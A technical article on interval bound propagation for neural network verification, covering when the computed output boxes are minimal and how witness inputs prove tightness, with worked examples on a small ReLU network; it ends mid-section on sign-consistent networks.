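# Minimal output boxes for neural networks: when interval bounds are tight and how to prove it

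## Neural networks, boxes and interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes bounds on the outputs of a neural network. It starts from a range for each input number and works through the network one layer at a time, using arithmetic on intervals instead of single numbers. The result is a lower and an upper bound for each output, and no input within the given ranges can produce an output outside these bounds. Such bounds matter most in verification, which tries to prove that a network behaves as required on a whole set of inputs. *Verified SHAP* (2026) describes bound propagation as a key ingredient of state-of-the-art verifiers, with IBP among its simplest forms. IBP bounds take little computation and are always valid, but they are often wider than necessary.

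Interval analysis is older than its use on neural networks. Ramon Moore conceived it in 1958 and published the first systematic book on it in 1966, according to his colleagues in *Ramon E. Moore (1929–2015)* (2016). Alefeld and Mayer (2000), in *Interval analysis*, credit Teruo Sunaga with an earlier paper that drew little attention until Moore's book appeared. Thrun (1994) and Hernández-Espinosa, Fernández-Redondo and Ortiz-Gómez (2003) used intervals to extract readable rules from trained networks. Later work used intervals to provide formal guarantees. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, presented ReluVal, to their knowledge the first system to prove security properties of networks with interval arithmetic. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably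 Robust Models*, used IBP to train classifiers with provable guarantees.

### Networks, boxes and images

A feedforward network is a chain of layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output vector into a new vector. In the simplest design, affine layers alternate with activation layers. An affine layer multiplies its input vector z by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b, which gives Wz + b. An activation layer applies one fixed function to every coordinate separately. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Verification takes the weights and biases learned in training as fixed.

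The following network is small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, all its biases are 0, and all its weights are 1 or −1:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y1 = h1 − h2, y2 = h1 + h2

For instance, the input (0.5, 0.25) gives hidden unit values of 0.75 and 0.25 and outputs y1 = 0.5 and y2 = 1.

A box is a product of closed intervals, one for each coordinate. In one dimension it is an interval, and in two dimensions it is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. If both inputs of the small network range over [−1, 1], the input box is a square. IBP sometimes describes a box by a vector l of lower bounds and a vector u of upper bounds, and sometimes by its centre c = (l + u)/2 and radius r = (u − l)/2. The radius is a vector because the box may be wider in some directions than in others.

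Many sets of inputs that people care about are boxes. If an attacker may change each pixel of a photograph by at most ε, the possible photographs form a box centred on the original with radius ε in every coordinate. Wang and colleagues instead allow each input its own range. For a network that steers an unmanned aircraft away from collisions, one input might be the speed of an intruding aircraft, ranging from 0 to 500 mph.

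The image of an input box is the set of outputs that the network produces on it. Affine layers shear and stretch the box, ReLU flattens parts of it, and after several layers the image can be a non-convex shape too complicated to describe in practice. Verifiers therefore work with an over-approximation, a set that contains the whole image and possibly some outputs that no input in the box produces. A method is sound if it always returns an over-approximation. IBP is sound, and the over-approximation it returns is a box.

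### Why verification needs bounds on the outputs

Gowal and colleagues consider properties of the form "aᵀy + d ≤ 0 for every input in the set", where y is the output vector and a and d are constants. Robust classification fits this form. A classifier outputs one score per class and picks the class with the highest score, so its answer is safe if each rival class's score minus the true class's score is at most zero on the whole input box.

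Testing individual inputs cannot establish this, even when an algorithm chooses them cleverly. Gowal and colleagues tested a small network on a handwritten eight, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. They ran projected gradient descent, a standard attack that follows the network's gradient towards a mistake, for 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points. The network still classified the worst picture the attack found as an "eight". An exhaustive search with an optimization solver then found a picture within the same limits that the network classified as a "two".

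If every point of an enclosing box satisfies the property, then every output does too, because the box contains every output. This is easy to check because a linear function reaches its maximum over a box at a corner, given by the upper bound of each output with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each output with a negative one. For robustness, the maximum is the upper bound of the rival class's score minus the lower bound of the true class's score.

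The argument does not run backwards. A property can hold for every output and still fail somewhere in the box. Wang and colleagues work through a toy controller for an unmanned aircraft whose inputs are the distance p to an intruder, between 4 and 6, and the intruder's angle of approach q, between 1 and 5. The output is a steering angle, which must not exceed 20. Two hidden units compute 2p + 3q and p + q, both positive throughout, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the output is the first minus the second. Interval arithmetic puts the first unit in [11, 27] and the second in [5, 11], and hence the output in [11 − 11, 27 − 5] = [0, 22]. That interval extends past 20. But the network simply computes p + 2q, which ranges over [6, 16]. The controller is safe, and the interval is too wide to prove it. (Cutting the range of q in half and repeating the arithmetic on each half gives [2, 20] overall,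 which is just enough.)

So a failed check with a loose box leaves it unknown whether the network is safe. Verification methods that can end this way are called incomplete. Complete methods give exact answers, but in the worst case they must enumerate an enormous number of cases, and Gowal and colleagues describe them as computationally demanding and difficult to scale.

### The propagation rules

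IBP needs one rule for each kind of layer. For an affine layer, a box with centre c and radius r becomes the box with

new centre = Wc + b, new radius = |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. To see where this comes from, write coordinate j of a point in the incoming box as c_j + t_j r_j, with t_j somewhere between −1 and 1. Coordinate i of the layer's output is then coordinate i of Wc + b plus the sum over j of W_ij r_j t_j. Each term of the sum is largest when t_j has the same sign as W_ij, and it then equals |W_ij| r_j; it is smallest, at −|W_ij| r_j, when the sign is opposite. The t_j can vary independently, because the incoming set is a box, so the whole sum can go as high as the total of the |W_ij| r_j and as low as minus that total. That total is coordinate i of |W|r.

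The rule thus gives the true minimum and maximum of each coordinate over the incoming box, though the network may not be able to reach every point of that box.

*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) writes the same rule in terms of endpoints. Let W⁺ be W with its negative entries set to 0, and W⁻ be W with its positive entries set to 0. The new lower bound is W⁺l + W⁻u + b, and the new upper bound is W⁺u + W⁻l + b. Only negative weights swap the lower and upper bounds. Gowal and colleagues prefer the centre-and-radius version for affine layers because it takes two matrix multiplications instead of four.

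For an activation, it is easier to work with the endpoints. ReLU is increasing, so its smallest value on an interval [l, u] is at l and its largest is at u, and the interval becomes [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. For example, [−2, 2] becomes [0, 2], and [−3, −1] becomes the single point 0. The same rule applies to the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, two older activations that are also increasing.

An ordinary evaluation of the network multiplies one vector by each weight matrix. IBP multiplies two, the centre by W and the radius by |W|, so bounding the outputs over a box takes about as much computation as evaluating the network at two points, however large the box is. This makes IBP fast enough to run at every step of training. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues trained a network with about 230,000 hidden units and 17 million parameters this way in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image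 Classification*, the conference version of their work.

Other methods take longer than IBP but give tighter bounds. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* ranks IBP as the fastest and loosest of the main methods. DeepPoly, next in the ranking, bounds each activation by linear functions and substitutes them back through the network in one pass. α-CROWN also tunes the slopes of those functions by gradient descent.

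### Why the bounds are sound

Let B0 be the input box and let Bk be the box that IBP computes after layer k. Both rules ensure that layer k sends every point in B(k−1) into Bk. The first layer therefore sends any input in B0 into B1, the second sends that point into B2, and so on until the output, which is in the last box. This holds for every input in B0, which proves that the last box contains the whole image.

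Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, rely on the same fact that a composition of sound steps is sound. *TorchLean* (2026), which formalizes neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, also derives an enclosure for the full network from consistent bounds at each node, in a form that a computer can check.

Wang and colleagues take a slightly different route, first showing that IBP is monotonic, meaning that if one input box lies inside another, its IBP output box lies inside the other's. A single input is a box of radius 0, for which IBP returns exactly the network's output, so that output must lie in the output box of any input box containing that input. Monotonicity also guarantees that splitting the input box, as in the steering example, never makes the bounds worse.

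All of this assumes exact real arithmetic, but computers round. Wang and colleagues describe a neuron with range [0.00000001, 0.00000002] on a machine that keeps only seven decimal places. The machine stores the range as [0, 0], and multiplying by a weight of 1000 still gives [0, 0] instead of [0.00001, 0.00002]. ReluVal therefore rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

Outward rounding ensures that the computed interval contains the exact value of the network's function, but a deployed network computes a rounded value, which may depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) proves that if the hardware may use any correct order, an interval computation that follows one particular order can miss a value the deployed network produces. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) defines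 both the network and the interval operations on floating-point numbers, and soundness also holds in this setting.

### The example network, propagated

For the small network above, with x1 and x2 in [−1, 1], the input box has centre (0, 0) and radius (1, 1). The first weight matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and its absolute value is a matrix of ones, so x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both have centre 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2. ReLU turns each interval [−2, 2] into [0, 2], which has centre 1 and radius 1. The second matrix has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1). It sends the centre (1, 1) to (0, 2), and its absolute value sends the radius (1, 1) to (2, 2).

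| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1 and x2 | 0 | 1 | [−1, 1] |
| x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 | 0 | 2 | [−2, 2] |
| h1 and h2 | 1 | 1 | [0, 2] |
| y1 = h1 − h2 | 0 | 2 | [−2, 2] |
| y2 = h1 + h2 | 2 | 2 | [0, 4] |

The output box has centre (0, 2), whereas the network's output at the centre of the input box is (0, 0). An affine layer maps the centre of its input box to the centre of its output box, but ReLU cuts off the lower half of each hidden interval, which moves its midpoint.

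Whether we can prove a property also depends on where we stop propagating. Suppose we want to prove y1 ≤ y2. The output box contains the point y1 = 2, y2 = 0, so we cannot prove this from the box. But y1 − y2 = (h1 − h2) − (h1 + h2) = −2·h2, and h2 lies in [0, 2], so the difference lies in [−4, 0] and the property holds. Gowal and colleagues use this trick in general, merging the last affine layer with the property and applying the bounds one layer earlier, which can only tighten the result.

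IBP bounds each output separately, giving −2 ≤ y1 ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ y2 ≤ 4. Soundness guarantees that every output lies within these bounds, but the smallest box around the image might be smaller. Which of the four bounds, if any, could move inwards without excluding an output that some input in the square produces?

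## What makes an enclosing box minimal, and how attained bounds prove it

For the small network on the square, three of the four IBP bounds are already as tight as possible. The fourth, y2 ≤ 4, can be tightened to y2 ≤ 2 but no further. To prove this, we need a definition of the best possible box and a test for it.

### The smallest box around the image

For a network f with outputs f1, …, fm and a closed box B of inputs, a box C is minimal if it contains the image of B under f and no other box inside C does. Minimality here refers to set inclusion, so a box that is narrower than C in one coordinate and wider in another does not count as smaller, even if it has less volume.

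There is at most one minimal box, because the intersection of two enclosing boxes is also an enclosing box. Suppose boxes C and D both contain the image. Their intersection consists of the points whose coordinates each lie between the larger of the two lower bounds and the smaller of the two upper bounds. It is therefore a box, and it contains the image because C and D both do. If C is minimal, the intersection must equal C, since it is an enclosing box inside C. So C lies inside D. Since D could be any enclosing box, a minimal box lies inside all of them. Two minimal boxes would therefore lie inside each other, so they would be equal.

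We can also write the minimal box down. Its side for output i is

[min f_i(x), max f_i(x)], with x ranging over B.

Each output coordinate f_i of a ReLU network reaches a minimum and a maximum on a closed, bounded input set because the network is continuous. The product of the intervals [min f_i, max f_i] contains the image. Any other enclosing box contains this product, because in each coordinate its lower bound must be at most min f_i and its upper bound at least max f_i.

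In his course slides *Interval Robotics*, Jaulin writes [A] for the smallest interval that encloses a set A of real numbers. This is the interval hull of A, and the minimal box is the interval hull of the image.

### Attained bounds as a proof

Computing min f_i and max f_i from scratch is an optimization problem over the whole input box. Checking a box that we already have can be much simpler. Suppose a sound method has returned a box with sides [l_i, u_i]. Then, for a continuous network on a closed input box:

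The box is minimal exactly when, for each output i, some input in B gives f_i = l_i and some input in B gives f_i = u_i.

To prove this, suppose first that an input x attains u_i. Every enclosing box contains f(x), so its upper bound for output i is at least u_i. The same argument works for lower bounds. If all 2m bounds have witnesses, every enclosing box contains ours, so ours is minimal. Conversely, suppose that no input attains u_i. Then the largest value of f_i is below u_i, and lowering u_i to that value gives a smaller box that still contains the image, so ours is not minimal.

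A proof of minimality therefore needs both soundness and witnesses. Soundness shows that the box contains every output, and the witnesses show that no smaller box does. Witnesses alone are not enough. In the small network, the inputs (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) give y1 = 1 and y1 = −1, so they attain both ends of [−1, 1], but y1 also takes many values outside that interval.

Jaulin has a one-dimensional example of a box that fails the test. For f(x) = x² + 2x + 4 on [−3, 4], interval arithmetic gives

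[0, 16] + [−6, 8] + 4 = [−2, 28].

The input 4 attains the upper bound of 28. No input attains the lower bound of −2, because f(x) = (x + 1)² + 3 is never below 3. The input −1 gives 3, so the minimal interval is [3, 28]. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound that is too low because it adds the smallest value of x², which occurs at 0, to the smallest value of 2x, which occurs at −3.

The criterion allows a different witness for each bound. Another of Jaulin's functions has the three outputs x1·x2, x1² and x1 − x2, and interval arithmetic gives its minimal box on every input box. On the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], the three upper bounds are 1, 1 and 2. An input attains the first only if x1 and x2 are equal, and the third only at (1, −1), so no single input attains all three. One input may also attain several bounds, so we need at most 2m witnesses. Checking each witness takes one evaluation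 of the network, although finding them can be hard.

An input that almost attains a bound also limits how loose that bound can be. If f_i(x) = u_i − δ, then the minimal upper bound lies between u_i − δ and u_i, so the computed bound is at most δ too high. For instance, (0.9, 0) gives y2 = 1.8 in the small network, so the minimal upper bound on y2 is between 1.8 and 4.

The minimal box depends only on the function and the input box, but the box that interval arithmetic returns also depends on how we write the function. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, give an example on the same square with outputs (x1 + x2)² and 4 sin((x1 − x2)/4). Interval arithmetic on these formulas gives [0, 4] and roughly [−1.92, 1.92]. The inputs (0, 0), (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (1, −1) attain the four bounds, so this box is minimal.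 Jafarpour and his co-authors then multiply out the square and expand the sine of a difference, which changes the formulas but not the function. Interval arithmetic now gives [−2, 4] and roughly [−1.98, 1.98], and no input attains −2 or either end of the second interval.

### The minimal box of the example

The test settles three of the four bounds of the small network immediately.

| IBP bound | Witness for the IBP bound | Minimal bound |
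| --- | --- | --- |
| y1 ≥ −2 | (1, −1) | −2 |
| y1 ≤ 2 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| y2 ≥ 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| y2 ≤ 4 | none | 2, with witness (1, 1) |

An input with y2 = 4 would need h1 = h2 = 2, so x1 + x2 = 2 and x1 − x2 = 2. This gives x1 = 2, which is outside the square. IBP's bound of 4 comes from adding two hidden values that no input in the square produces together.

This shows only that 4 is too high. We can find the right bound by checking which hidden units are positive. If both are, then y2 = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only one is, then y2 equals x1 + x2 or x1 − x2, and both are at most 2 on the square. If neither is, then y2 = 0. So y2 ≤ 2 in every case, and the input (1, 1) gives h1 = 2, h2 = 0 and y2 = 2. The minimal interval for y2 is [0, 2], and the minimal box is [−2, 2] × [0, 2].

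*Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* measures the gap between a computed interval and the minimal one as the difference in their widths, which is one of two common measures.

The 2020 paper calls this difference the excess width and gives an upper bound on it that, for a fixed network, shrinks only if the input intervals shrink. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) instead divides the minimal width by the IBP width to get the propagation tightness. For y2, the excess width is 4 − 2 = 2 and the propagation tightness is 2/4 = 0.5. For y1, they are 0 and 1.

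These numbers apply to only one input box. An inclusion function is a rule that returns a box enclosing the image of any input box, and Jaulin calls it minimal only if the returned box is always the smallest possible. IBP is not minimal in this sense even for y1, although its interval for y1 is minimal on the whole square. Consider the smaller box inside the square where x1 ranges over [0.5, 1] and x2 over [0, 0.5]. IBP puts h1 in [0.5, 1.5] and h2 in [0, 1], so it puts y1 in [−0.5, 1.5]. Both hidden units are non-negative before ReLU on this box, so y1 = 2·x2, which ranges over [0, 1]. IBP's interval is therefore twice as wide as the minimal one.

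### Open input sets and jumps

A tight bound may have no witness if the input box is not closed. On the open square, where both inputs lie strictly between −1 and 1, y1 is always below 2, since y1 ≤ h1 and x1 + x2 < 2. But 2 is still the smallest valid upper bound, because inputs close to (1, 1) give values of y1 as close to 2 as we like.

Jafarpour and colleagues define the minimal bounds with an infimum and a supremum, which covers this case. The infimum of f_i is its greatest lower bound and the supremum is its least upper bound, whether or not any input attains them. The smallest closed interval that contains all values of f_i runs from the infimum to the supremum. The proof then needs, instead of a witness, an input for every δ > 0 whose output is within δ of the bound. For y1 ≤ 2, the input (1 − δ/2, 1 − δ/2) gives y1 = 2 − δ. If the network is also continuous on the closed square,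 the point (1, 1) still proves that the bound is minimal, although it lies outside the open square, because inputs inside approach it and their outputs approach f(1, 1).

Continuity matters for the same reason. Let H(t) be 1 for t ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, and consider the one-input network ReLU(x) − H(x − 1) on the closed interval [0, 1]. Its output equals x for x < 1 and drops to 0 at x = 1, so the minimal upper bound is 1, but no input attains it.

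### A minimal box can still contain unreachable outputs

With a single output, the minimal interval equals the image of the input box. The line segment between witnesses for the two bounds stays inside the box. The output varies continuously along this segment, so by the intermediate value theorem it takes every value between the bounds.

With two outputs, this argument treats each output separately and doesn't show which pairs of values the network can output. In the small network, |y1| ≤ y2 always holds, because the difference of two non-negative numbers is at most their sum in absolute value. Together with y2 ≤ 2, this confines the image to the triangle with vertices (0, 0), (2, 2) and (−2, 2). Every point of the triangle is reachable, because the input (y2/2, y1/2) produces the output (y1, y2). So the image is exactly this triangle, which has area 4, while the minimal box has area 8 and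 the IBP box has area 16.

Half the minimal box is therefore unreachable, including the corners (2, 0) and (−2, 0), even though the triangle touches all four sides. The unreachable share can be even larger when a network returns the same number twice, because its image is then part of the diagonal, which has no area.

Every output of the small network satisfies y2 ≥ y1, but we can't prove this from the minimal box because its corner (2, 0) does not satisfy the inequality. The bounds on y1 and y2 can't be tightened, so, as before, we need to bound the difference y2 − y1 as a separate output. Its minimal interval is [0, 4], with witnesses (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the lower bound of 0 proves the property.

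Bounding y2 − y1 and y2 + y1 instead of y1 and y2 encloses the image in a tilted rectangle. Both new quantities have the minimal interval [0, 4], which gives the square with vertices (0, 0), (2, 2), (0, 4) and (−2, 2). This square implies y2 ≥ y1 but not y2 ≤ 2. It has area 8, the same as the minimal box. No rectangle around the triangle can have a smaller area, since a rectangle that encloses a triangle has at least twice its area. The smallest enclosing rectangle is therefore not unique once we allow tilted ones. The intersection of the square and the minimal box is exactly the triangle. If the image were not convex, no number of linear bounds would recover it exactly.

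### Minimal bounds on score differences decide robustness

Classifiers raise the same issue, because robustness depends on how the scores compare with one another. Suppose a classifier has c classes with scores (or logits) y1, …, yc, and t is the true class. Mao and colleagues take the c − 1 differences y_i − y_t as the outputs. They prove that, for a continuous classifier, class t scores strictly highest everywhere in the closed input box if and only if the minimal upper bound on every difference is negative.

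By continuity, some input, called a witness, attains the minimal upper bound on y_i − y_t. If class t beats class i at every input, it does so at the witness, so the bound is negative. Conversely, if the bound is negative, the difference is negative at every input, so t always beats i. When the bound is zero or positive, the witness is a concrete input on which class i ties with or beats t. On an open input set the equivalence can fail, because the difference can be negative everywhere and still have supremum 0.

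The minimal box decides robustness exactly, even though it can contain unreachable points. Robustness requires only that each difference be negative, and the minimal box gives the exact range of each difference, so it doesn't matter which differences occur together.

For the small network, let y2 be the true class's score. The minimal upper bound on y1 − y2 is 0, attained at (1, 1), where both classes score 2, so the true class does not have the strictly higher score everywhere. If we raise the bias of y2 by 0.1, the minimal upper bound on the difference falls to −0.1, which proves robustness. The minimal box around the two scores would not prove it, because subtracting the lowest y2 from the highest y1 gives an upper bound of 2 − 0.1 = 1.9.

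IBP has no such guarantee even when it bounds the score differences, because its bounds may not be minimal. Mao and colleagues give an example of a small network on the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. The rival's score minus the true class's score is never above −0.3, so the network is robust, but IBP's upper bound on this difference is 0.6, so IBP can't prove robustness.

### Tight inclusion functions and Lipschitz bounds

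Davydov, Jafarpour and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Analysis of Interval Reachability for Robust Implicit and Feedforward Neural Networks*, use the name "tight inclusion function" for the rule that returns the minimal box for every input box. They compare it with another common way to bound a network, the Lipschitz constant. On an input box B, this is the smallest number L such that

‖f(x) − f(z)‖ ≤ L·‖x − z‖ for all x and z in B,

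where the norm ‖·‖ is the largest absolute value among a vector's coordinates. It limits how fast any output can change.

Their theorem is that the widest side of the minimal box is at most L times the widest side of the input box. For the output with the widest side, each of the two bounds has a witness, and the side's width is the difference between the output's values at those witnesses. By the definition of L, this difference is at most L times the distance between the witnesses. That distance is at most the widest side of the input box, because both witnesses lie in the box.

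In the small network, L = 2. Where both hidden units are positive, y1 = 2·x2 and y2 = 2·x1, so changing an input can change an output by twice as much. The outputs change no faster elsewhere. The square has width 2, so the theorem allows sides of width up to 4. The side for y1 has this maximum width, while the side for y2 has width 2.

We can also use L to find an enclosing box. The centre of the square gives the output (0, 0), and every input is within 1 of the centre, so both outputs lie in [−2, 2]. This box and the IBP box [−2, 2] × [0, 4] both include values of y2 that the network never outputs, negative ones in the first and ones above 2 in the second. Since both boxes enclose all the outputs, so does their intersection, [−2, 2] × [0, 2], which is the minimal box.

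The minimal box lies inside every enclosing box, so it lies inside the Lipschitz box even without the theorem. The theorem adds a limit on the minimal box's size. Neither box is easy to compute in practice. Davydov and colleagues note that finding a tight inclusion function is intractable in general, and they estimate it.

### Weaker uses of "tight"

Not every use of "tight" in the literature implies minimality. Wang and colleagues use "theoretically tightest" bound to mean the true output range, but in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters*, Meyer (2023) looks for the tightest box that one particular technique can deliver. The technique evaluates a function at two opposite corners of a box and adds an error term where a derivative might change sign. Meyer does not know in advance how best to divide the network into parts, so he applies the technique to every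 run of consecutive layers and intersects all the boxes that end at the same layer. The intersection is an enclosing box at least as small as each of the original boxes, but it may not be minimal, because all of them may share a bound that no input attains.

"Tightest" can also refer to the approximation of a single neuron, but the tightest approximation of each neuron can give looser bounds on the network's output. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two inputs in [−1, 1] and two hidden sigmoid units, where the aim is to prove that one score always exceeds the other. Verifiers often enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines. The lines that enclose the least area bound the score difference by [−0.079, 6.073], so the proof fails. Tangents at the two ends of the sigmoid's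 input range lie much further from the curve but give [0.177, 5.817], so the proof succeeds. Zhang and colleagues also compared three verifiers with different notions of a tight approximation on 20 networks. VeriNet certified the largest perturbations on 13 of them and DeepCert on the other 7, so neither notion was reliably better. For networks with non-negative weights, they prove that their own tightest approximation of each neuron is also the tightest for the whole network, but only among linear approximations of this kind.

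IBP can produce a loose output box even when every step is tight. Its affine and ReLU rules each return the minimal box for their layer, given the box that layer receives, but IBP still gives the loose bound y2 ≤ 4 for the small network.

Some authors call bounds tight when they are close together. Mao and colleagues point out that Shi and colleagues (2021) define tightness as the width of the IBP box. By that definition, dividing the last layer's weights by 1000 would make the small network's bounds a thousand times tighter. The IBP interval for y2 would shrink to [0, 0.004] and the minimal interval to [0, 0.002], so the IBP interval would still be twice as wide as it needs to be.

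## When interval propagation gives the minimal box

IBP can be loose on a whole network even though each of its steps is tight, because a later layer combines several hidden bounds and different inputs may attain them. IBP gives the minimal box exactly when, for every output bound, a single input attains all the hidden bounds used to compute it.

### A single layer is always exact

For one affine layer followed by an activation that never decreases, such as ReLU, IBP gives the minimal box on every input box. A unit with weights w_j and bias b applies the activation to its pre-activation, the sum of the w_j x_j plus b. The pre-activation is largest at the corner of the input box where x_j = u_j for every positive weight and x_j = l_j for every negative weight, and smallest at the opposite corner. A larger pre-activation never gives a smaller output, so the same two corners attain the output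 bounds. Every bound therefore has a witness, which makes the box minimal. *Probabilistically True and Tight Bounds for Robust Deep Neural Network Training* (Alsubaihi, Bibi et al., 2019) states the one-layer bounds in this form for any non-decreasing activation.

*Learning Quasi-LPV Models and Robust Control Invariant Sets with Reduced Conservativeness* (2025) uses IBP only for networks with monotonic activations, for which the interval's endpoints are enough to compute the activation's range. Interval bounds are also exact for a single layer with another continuous activation if we compute the activation's true range on the pre-activation interval. The pre-activation takes every value in that interval, so some input, not necessarily a corner of the input box, attains each extreme. For example, (x1 − x2)² on the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] has the lower bound 0, with witness (0, 0).

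The input corner where a unit reaches its bound depends on the signs of the unit's weights, so this corner may differ between units. In the small network, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) reaches its upper bound of 2 only at (1, 1), and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) reaches its upper bound of 2 only at (1, −1). The hidden box [0, 2] × [0, 2] is minimal, but no input produces its corner (2, 2).

IBP passes only this box to the next layer, so the box may include combinations of hidden values that the network cannot produce, as *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) points out.

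### The criterion for the next layer

Suppose an output y is a weighted sum of hidden units h_k with weights v_k, plus a bias, and IBP has computed the interval [L_k, U_k] for each h_k. To get the upper bound on y, IBP uses U_k where v_k is positive and L_k where v_k is negative. For any input x, y(x) therefore falls short of the IBP upper bound by

Σ v_k (U_k − h_k(x)) + Σ |v_k| (h_k(x) − L_k),

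where the first sum runs over the units with positive weights and the second over those with negative weights. No term is negative, because IBP is sound, so the total is 0 only if every term is 0. This gives the criterion:

An input attains the IBP upper bound on y exactly when it puts every positively weighted hidden unit at its upper bound U_k and every negatively weighted one at its lower bound L_k.

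For the lower bound on y, swap U_k and L_k.

When no such input exists, the IBP bound exceeds the minimal one by the smallest shortfall over the input box. For y2 = h1 + h2 on the square, the shortfall is (2 − h1) + (2 − h2). Its smallest value is 2, at (1, 1), which is the difference between IBP's bound of 4 and the minimal bound of 2.

Interval analysts used similar tests before anyone applied them to networks like these. Hansen (1997), in *Sharpness in Interval Computations*, showed that one can tell whether a computed bound on a rational function is sharp by tracking which endpoints of the input interval each step uses. Stahl (1997), in *A sufficient condition for non-overestimation in interval arithmetic*, gave a test that compares intermediate values and takes little computation. Passing Stahl's test proves that the computed range is exact, but failing it doesn't prove that the range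 is inexact.

### Working backwards through ReLU layers

In a deeper network, the hidden bounds U_k and L_k may be loose. We can check this by working backwards from the output. We use the criterion to find which bound each unit in the last hidden layer must attain, then determine what this requires of the unit's pre-activation.

| Bound that the ReLU unit must attain | Value of that bound | Requirement on the pre-activation |
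| --- | --- | --- |
| Upper | Positive | Equal to its IBP upper bound |
| Upper | 0 | None, because the unit is 0 for every input |
| Lower | Positive | Equal to its IBP lower bound |
| Lower | 0 | At most 0 |

If the pre-activation must equal one of its IBP bounds, we apply the criterion again to the previous layer, and so on until we reach the inputs, where attaining an upper or lower bound means x_j = u_j or x_j = l_j. The output bound has a witness exactly when a single input vector x meets all the requirements.

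The last row of the table gives a looser requirement for ReLU networks. If a unit's pre-activation ranges over [−2, 2], its lower bound after ReLU is 0, and any input that makes the pre-activation non-positive attains that bound, even if the pre-activation doesn't reach −2. Because this requirement is an inequality, it doesn't force each earlier unit to take a specific value.

Because of this slack, a loose bound in the middle of a network does not always loosen the output bounds. Suppose we add one more unit to the small network, z = ReLU(1 − y2). IBP gives y2 in [0, 4], so 1 − y2 is in [−3, 1] and z is in [0, 1]. Both bounds on z are attained: the input (1, 1) gives y2 = 2 and so z = 0, since any y2 ≥ 1 is enough, and the input (0, 0) gives y2 = 0 and so z = 1. The interval for z is therefore minimal, although the interval for y2 is twice as wide as the minimal one. If we change the bias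 from 1 to 5, the slack disappears. IBP then gives z in [1, 5], but z = 1 requires y2 = 4, which is impossible. The minimal interval is [3, 5].

### The small network on different boxes

IBP is exact for y1 on the square but not for y2. The upper bound y2 ≤ 4 is reached only if h1 = h2 = 2, which would require x2 to be both 1 and −1.

Since y1 = h1 − h2, y1 reaches its upper bound of 2 only when h1 = 2 and h2 = 0. h1 equals 2 only at the input (1, 1), where x1 − x2 = 0 and therefore h2 = 0. By symmetry, y1 reaches its lower bound of −2 at (1, −1).

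The ReLUs make the bounds on y1 tight because they cut off the negative values that IBP would otherwise subtract. Without them, y1 would be (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, which ranges over [−2, 2], but IBP would subtract one interval [−2, 2] from another and return [−4, 4]. No input reaches the upper bound of 4, because that would require both x1 + x2 = 2, which holds only at (1, 1), and x1 − x2 = −2, which holds only at (−1, 1).

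They don't help when neither pre-activation can be negative, as on the box [0.5, 1] × [0, 0.5], where IBP's interval for y1 was twice as wide as the minimal one. Its upper bound of 1.5 requires both h1 = 1.5, which happens only when x1 = 1, and h2 = 0, which happens only when x1 = 0.5.

The position of the box matters even when its size stays the same. If we keep x2 in [−1, 1] and slide the range of x1 to the right, y1 loses its tightness gradually:

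| Range of x1 | IBP interval for y1 | Minimal interval for y1 | Propagation tightness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [−2, 0] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | 1 |
| [−1, 1] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | 1 |
| [0, 2] | [−3, 3] | [−2, 2] | 2/3 |
| [1, 3] | [−4, 4] | [−2, 2] | 1/2 |

For instance, when x1 ranges over [0, 2], h1 reaches its upper bound of 3 only at (2, 1), where h2 = 1, but the IBP upper bound on y1 requires h2 = 0. For intervals of x1 further to the right, the tightness stays at 1/2 because both hidden units are active everywhere.

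### Sign-consistent networks are exact on every box

Sign-consistent networks meet the criterion wherever the box is. A path runs from an input to an output along non-zero weights, passing through one unit in each layer, and its sign is the product of the signs of those weights. A network is sign-consistent if, for every input and every output, all paths between them have the same sign. Different input-output pairs may have different signs.

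The small network is not sign-consistent. The path from x2 to y2 through h1 is positive, and the one through h2 is negative. These two paths required x2 = 1 and x2 = −1. The paths from x1 to y1 also differ in sign, but the slack resolved that conflict on the square.

To prove that IBP is exact for a sign-consistent network with ReLU or other non-decreasing activations, we fix one output and set each input to its upper end if its paths to that output are positive and to its lower end if they are negative. We then show that the output at this corner of the input box equals its IBP upper bound.

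Every hidden unit on these paths also has a single sign, in the sense that all paths from it to the output have the same sign. Otherwise, we could take one path from an input to the unit and continue it in two ways, and the two complete paths would have different signs. Call a unit positive or negative accordingly. (If no input has a path to a unit, the unit is constant, so its two bounds coincide and it meets any requirement.)

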